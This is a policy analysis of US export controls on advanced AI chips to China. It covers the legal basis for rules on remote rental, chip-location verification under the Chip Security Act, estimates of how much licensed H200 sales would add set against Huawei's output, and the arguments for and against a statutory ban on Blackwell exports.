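The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. ECRA covers the export and transfer of items, and BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's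 claims about past arrangements contestable, and a data centre operator that had followed the earlier advice would have a strong defence against a penalty.

A data centre would struggle to challenge the new rule before being penalised, though. ECRA's exemption from judicial review applies whether officials do too much or too little, and an *ultra vires* claim must show that BIS violated a specific prohibition. ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS from regulating computing services.

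The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If Commerce is reluctant to enforce it, a change of position in the White House could quickly undo it.

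That is a good reason to put remote access into the defense bill. According to Eastland, the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that negotiators cleared includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress can clearly regulate such services, so a statute would settle the dispute over BIS's authority and survive a change of policy. How much the statute adds will depend on the final wording, especially whether BIS must refuse such rentals or only require a licence.

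### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, which negotiators also cleared for the defense bill, targets diversion. Its fullest recent text is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in the House in June 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to issue a final rule requiring some means of verifying whether advanced data-centre chips sent abroad have been illegally diverted.

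Instead of electronic tracking, Commerce could sometimes accept regular inspections at the buyer's site or periodic statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips. It could also accept a software check, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server at a known location and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. The requirements could vary by region and company. For example, Commerce might accept a written statement from Microsoft in Norway but demand location checks from an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia. The department could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user.

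The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. A check could therefore reveal that 500 B200s had gone missing from Kuala Lumpur, but nobody could turn them off. The check would help investigators learn of the loss sooner, within days or months, and BIS could then refuse the buyer any more chips. In the Megaspeed case, investigators were still trying to establish the facts two years later.

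Industry groups had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, and trade associations warned that it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The first objection is much weaker now that Nvidia has announced, on 30 November, that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits.

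Commerce would keep considerable discretion. The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting three other departments and finding, among other things, that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The amendment also applies ECRA's exemption from judicial review to the new requirements, so nobody could use the Administrative Procedure Act to contest a waiver or a weak rule.

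The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors can be deceived, and a tracking system has to withstand tampering by buyers. Location checks also cannot detect remote rental. A B200 that stayed in Malaysia would pass every check even if a customer in Shanghai were using it full-time, so Commerce would still need the data centre to report truthfully who its customers were.

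## Arguments for and against fixing the ban in statute

A senator could oppose selling Blackwell chips to China and still vote against a statutory ban, because a ban would also take the decision away from officials. Her view of that may depend on how far she trusts future Presidents, how fast she expects chips to change and what the government may one day need to offer in negotiations. The Trump administration took this position in January 2026, when it was refusing to allow Blackwell sales to China while Sacks attacked the bill that would have made the refusal compulsory.

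### How much licensed sales would add

Estimates of what China would gain from licensed sales vary widely, mostly because researchers disagree about how many chips China can make for itself.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, even if Huawei produced twice as much as the highest public forecasts. Sellers later asked for 3.4 million chips, close to McGuire's figure, but BIS approved fewer than 1 million.

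Egan and Sanders started instead from the cap in the January rule. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that AMD's sales of the MI325X came to another 97,000 in H200 terms. They assumed that American users had bought about 85 per cent of these. China could buy half that amount:

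0.5 × 0.85 × 2,097,000 = 891,000

They estimated China's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s by averaging two forecasts, one more than twice the other. In March the Institute for Progress (2026), another think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to 1 million chips, about four times what China could make.

More recent figures for Huawei shrink these ratios. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. (The H100 and H200 use the same processor, so they count equally here.) One of the forecasts that Egan and Sanders averaged assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold Huawei back. Huawei seems to have got round the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total and probably uses slower, more plentiful memory.

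| Source of the estimate | China could buy | China could make in 2026 | Purchases ÷ output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| Institute for Progress, March | up to 1 million | about 250,000 | 4 |
| The January cap with Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone | 890,000 | 880,000 | 1.0 |

If Beijing had let in all 879,868 chips that BIS approved, they would have given China about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

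The approved sales would have increased China's existing stock of AI computing power by about a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that stock at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips. Smugglers may already have supplied nearly as much as the approved sales would have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, in a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

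The Institute for Progress estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.3 and 6.7 times. The lowest figure assumes that Chinese demand is very high and that American developers don't use the Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

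But the January rule does limit sales, and Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check of what BIS actually approved. Nvidia's output for 2026 comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, 26 times Huawei's. If 880,000 of those went to China, the ratio would be

(23 − 0.88) ÷ (0.88 + 0.88) = 12.6

The American lead would halve but still be very large, though this comparison overstates the American side because Nvidia also sells to other countries. The same number of B200s would have the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output. The case for withholding Blackwells is therefore considerably stronger than that for withholding a capped number of H200s.

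### Whether sales would hold Huawei back

Nvidia and Sacks argue that selling chips to China weakens its chip industry. Developers who have written software for Nvidia's processors find it hard to switch, so sales keep Chinese AI on American technology. Sales also deprive Huawei of revenue that it would spend on better chips. Huang complained to investors in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and told Congress in a written statement on 1 December 2026 that the country could not cede leadership in AI infrastructure to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Before the H200 dispute, CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) made a similar case against the original controls, three months after BIS issued them.

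Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman who opposes the chip bills. But these figures do not show that H200 sales would have slowed Huawei's growth. Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of 3 million H100s this year and Huawei can make 880,000. If Nvidia sells them another 880,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with twice as many chips. The Institute for Progress made this argument in December 2025, adding that the Chinese government would keep requiring companies to buy Chinese chips whatever the US did.

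The dispute therefore depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or parts. In 2026 it appears to be short of parts. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is far more optimistic about China's supply of processors. It calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions a year if they gave all their advanced capacity to Huawei. Epoch AI expects the memory gap with Nvidia to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If China's memory makers caught up, Huawei might run short of customers instead, and the case for selling chips to China would improve.

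Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, by contrast, said in May 2026 that China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). But Chinese buyers were paying high prices for H200 servers by October, which suggests otherwise.

The claim about dependence is weaker. Louis-Vincent Gave, head of a financial research firm, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, since the seller hopes to gain power over customers once they are hooked. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected the same idea in January, saying that China could not be made "addicted" because it was determined to build its own industry, and that American chips would only help it in the meantime. (Amodei has an interest too, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.) A CNAS article (2025) points out that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to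 replace Nvidia long before the United States restricted its chips. Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association told state media in January that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better", Khawam reports.

American policy has also made dependence on American chips look unwise to China. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found that many commentators thought imported chips useful but feared relying on a supply that Washington could restrict at will. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese chip market, since Beijing was blocking purchases that Washington had approved. It recommended that Washington protect its position in the rest of the world and stop trying to contain China technologically. The same facts support the case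 for a ban equally well, because selling chips to Chinese companies brings little influence if Beijing will not let them depend on Nvidia.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that withholding chips fails, because smuggling has undermined the controls and a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* answers that the controls only had to prolong an American lead during a critical period, and quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. In January, Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 per cent at most, and he too blamed a shortage of computing power. Chinese executives have some reason to complain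 about controls they want lifted, but DeepSeek also delayed a model after technical trouble training it on Chinese chips.

### A commitment that outlasts one President

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already refuses to license exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, so a statutory ban would change whether people expect China to get them later.

Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the hearing on 3 December that the door to China must be locked and "the key must be thrown away", according to the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published. If China believed that no official could license a Blackwell, it would have less reason to hold out for one. China refused the H20 in 2025 and was offered the H200 within months. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and an analyst writing for the Council on Foreign Relations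 warned that China could demand Blackwells next.

One argument against a firm ban is that it would encourage investment in Huawei by assuring investors that Nvidia's best chips will stay out of China for years. But a ban would probably add only a little to their incentive, because even under licensing, the American reversals over the H20 and Beijing's own import limits have given them good reason to invest.

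S. 4456 would not necessarily ban Blackwell exports permanently, because officials could move the chips into the tier that BIS may license once the freeze on the bill's thresholds ended. Khawam notes that a 24-month freeze would last for most of Trump's remaining term and come up for review just as he was leaving office, which Khawam thinks signals distrust and invites resistance. The Business Times likewise warns that statutes tend to weaken when the executive carries them out reluctantly. Both parties think BIS has too few experts, and a President who felt constrained by Congress might not help it hire more.

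A statutory ban might also give companies more certainty. The sudden halt to H20 sales in 2025 left Nvidia with chips it could not use, and no company would build up stock for a market that Congress had closed. But this benefit is small for Blackwells, because Nvidia already cannot sell them to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. For the H200, the certifications in S. 4456 would add uncertainty.

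### Chips as something to trade

A ban would take chips out of trade negotiations. Supporters and opponents agree on this and disagree about whether it is a good thing.

Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's controls on rare earths frightened Washington into a technological truce that may give up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. If a statute barred the President from licensing Blackwells, China could not press him to offer them. The Business Times expects the bills to produce law that a future President "could not trade away over dinner". He could truthfully tell Beijing that only Congress had the power to allow the sales, and American negotiators have long used Congress in this way.

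The cost would appear if China cut off the magnets that American carmakers need and would resume supplies only in return for 10,000 B200s. Those have the computing power of

10,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = 22,700 H100s

or about 2.6 per cent of what Huawei will make in 2026. A President might reasonably think that a fair price for keeping car factories open. Khawam defends the lack of an emergency waiver by arguing that no plausible emergency would require the United States to send advanced chips to China. That is true of emergencies in which China needs the chips, but in this case the United States would need what China gave in exchange.

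Under a ban, the President could still offer lower tariffs, chip-design software or, with notice to Congress, H200s. Small concessions also tend to grow. If 10,000 B200s could reopen the magnet trade once, China would have reason to threaten to cut it off again and ask for 100,000. But China has no reason to behave well in the hope of getting a chip that officials can never license, as critics of decoupling argued in 2023. How much the United States would lose from a ban therefore depends on whether Presidents would use the chips to win concessions or give them away under pressure. BIS relaxed controls during the 2025 rare earth talks, which is evidence that they would give them away.

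### Lobbying

Under discretionary licensing, a chipmaker has to persuade only a few officials, and ultimately just the President. Huang met Trump shortly before the administration approved H200 exports. Gregory Meeks has also pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before that approval. Nobody has shown that the gift affected the decision, but outsiders can't easily rule out such influence when one man can decide. To loosen a statutory ban, Nvidia would need a majority in both chambers of Congress and a recorded vote.

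Nvidia is good at lobbying Congress too. At the 3 December hearing, Senator Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act. Negotiators dropped the act from the defense bill in 2025. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill. Lobbying can also work through public opinion. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days in very similar words, and two of their posts contained the same typo. A publication called Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

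A ban that is hard to lobby away would also keep in force a decision shaped by the political mood when Congress wrote it. Leaders of both parties became more supportive of the chip bills in November 2026 during a scandal about Huang's private life, which gave them little information about how fast Chinese chips would improve.

### Allies and retaliation

The former congressman writing in Townhall voted for the 1998 satellite law and now regrets its effects. He fears that the chip bills would also lead foreign customers to build on Chinese technology instead of American. His comparison fits the Blackwell ban poorly, because the ban doesn't restrict sales to friendly countries.

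The concern about allies applies more to the MATCH Act than to the chip ban. This third bill, which negotiators have also cleared for the defense package, covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies over matching restrictions, then apply American controls to foreign companies. The Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands has a lot to lose. Negotiators have softened one clause so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of being barred from doing so. A senator worried about allies could vote against the MATCH Act and still support the chip ban if the two came up separately, but the defense bill combines them.

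China may also retaliate. The Business Times expects Beijing to regard the package as an escalation, and China has already used rare earths effectively as leverage. But China cannot legally buy Blackwells now, so the ban itself would remove only the hope of buying them later. Cancelling the H200 licences would take away chips it can buy now, although Beijing has been keeping most of them out. The new limits on chipmaking machines would probably anger Beijing more, because China needs the machines to make its own chips.

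### When a limit goes out of date

The most common objection to a statutory ban is that it cannot keep up with technology. The Asia Society notes that fixed technical thresholds quickly become outdated in fast-moving industries, and describes a sliding scale that lets American companies keep selling in China while protecting the best chips. Khawam proposes extending notice-and-block review to Blackwells, which would also let an administration quietly withdraw a sale after learning that Congress objected.

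The objection applies only to loosening controls, because the main chip bills set minimum restrictions and BIS could still use its existing powers to restrict more chips whenever it saw a new danger.

Take the H200, which BIS could license for China in 2026. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Its Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, should therefore perform about 4,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, giving it a TPP of

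4,000 × 8 = 32,000

That is twice the H200's, and Huawei promises three times the memory bandwidth. Suppose that the Ascend 970 goes on sale on 1 November 2028 and Nvidia asks to compete with the B200, whose TPP of 36,000 is fairly close. Suppose also that the defense bill became law on 20 December 2026, that the Secretary submitted the required strategy three months later, and that BIS takes 38 days to write a new rule, as it did for the H200. Ignoring the time that BIS needs to process an application, Nvidia could get its first licence on these dates:

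| System | Earliest licence for a B200 | Reason for the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS policy alone | 9 December 2028 | BIS writes a rule |
| Notice to Congress for all chips | 8 January 2029 | BIS writes a rule, then gives 30 days' notice |
| S. 4456 with an 18-month freeze | 8 January 2029 | The same, because the freeze ended in September |
| S. 4456 with a 24-month freeze | 19 April 2029 | The freeze lasts until 20 March, then BIS gives 30 days' notice |
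| A permanent ban with fixed thresholds | December 2029 | Congress must amend the law, at best in the next defense bill |

A ban with an adjustable threshold would delay an administration willing to adjust it by only one to four months, but an unwilling or divided administration could take much longer. The objection that a statute is too slow to change applies to the permanent version. Congress was slow to undo its export limits on oil and satellites, so December 2029 is an optimistic date for it to change a permanent ban.

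If Nvidia could have sold China 500,000 B200s a year at $40,000 each, a year's delay would cost it

500,000 × $40,000 = $20 billion

in revenue. The true loss would probably be smaller, because Nvidia could sell many of the chips elsewhere and Beijing might not admit them.

Officials could also make the opposite mistake and allow exports because Huawei has a chip that beats the H200 on paper, before Huawei can make it in quantity. Suppose memory is still scarce, Huawei makes only 100,000 Ascend 970s in the first year, and BIS has meanwhile let Nvidia sell 500,000 B200s to China. Huawei's chips would add the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, and Nvidia's would add 1.1 million. BIS could stop further shipments within weeks of noticing, but it could not recall the chips already in China. Developers have typically used a generation of chips to train their leading models for about four years,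 according to the Institute for Progress, so B200s delivered in 2029 might still be training models in 2032.
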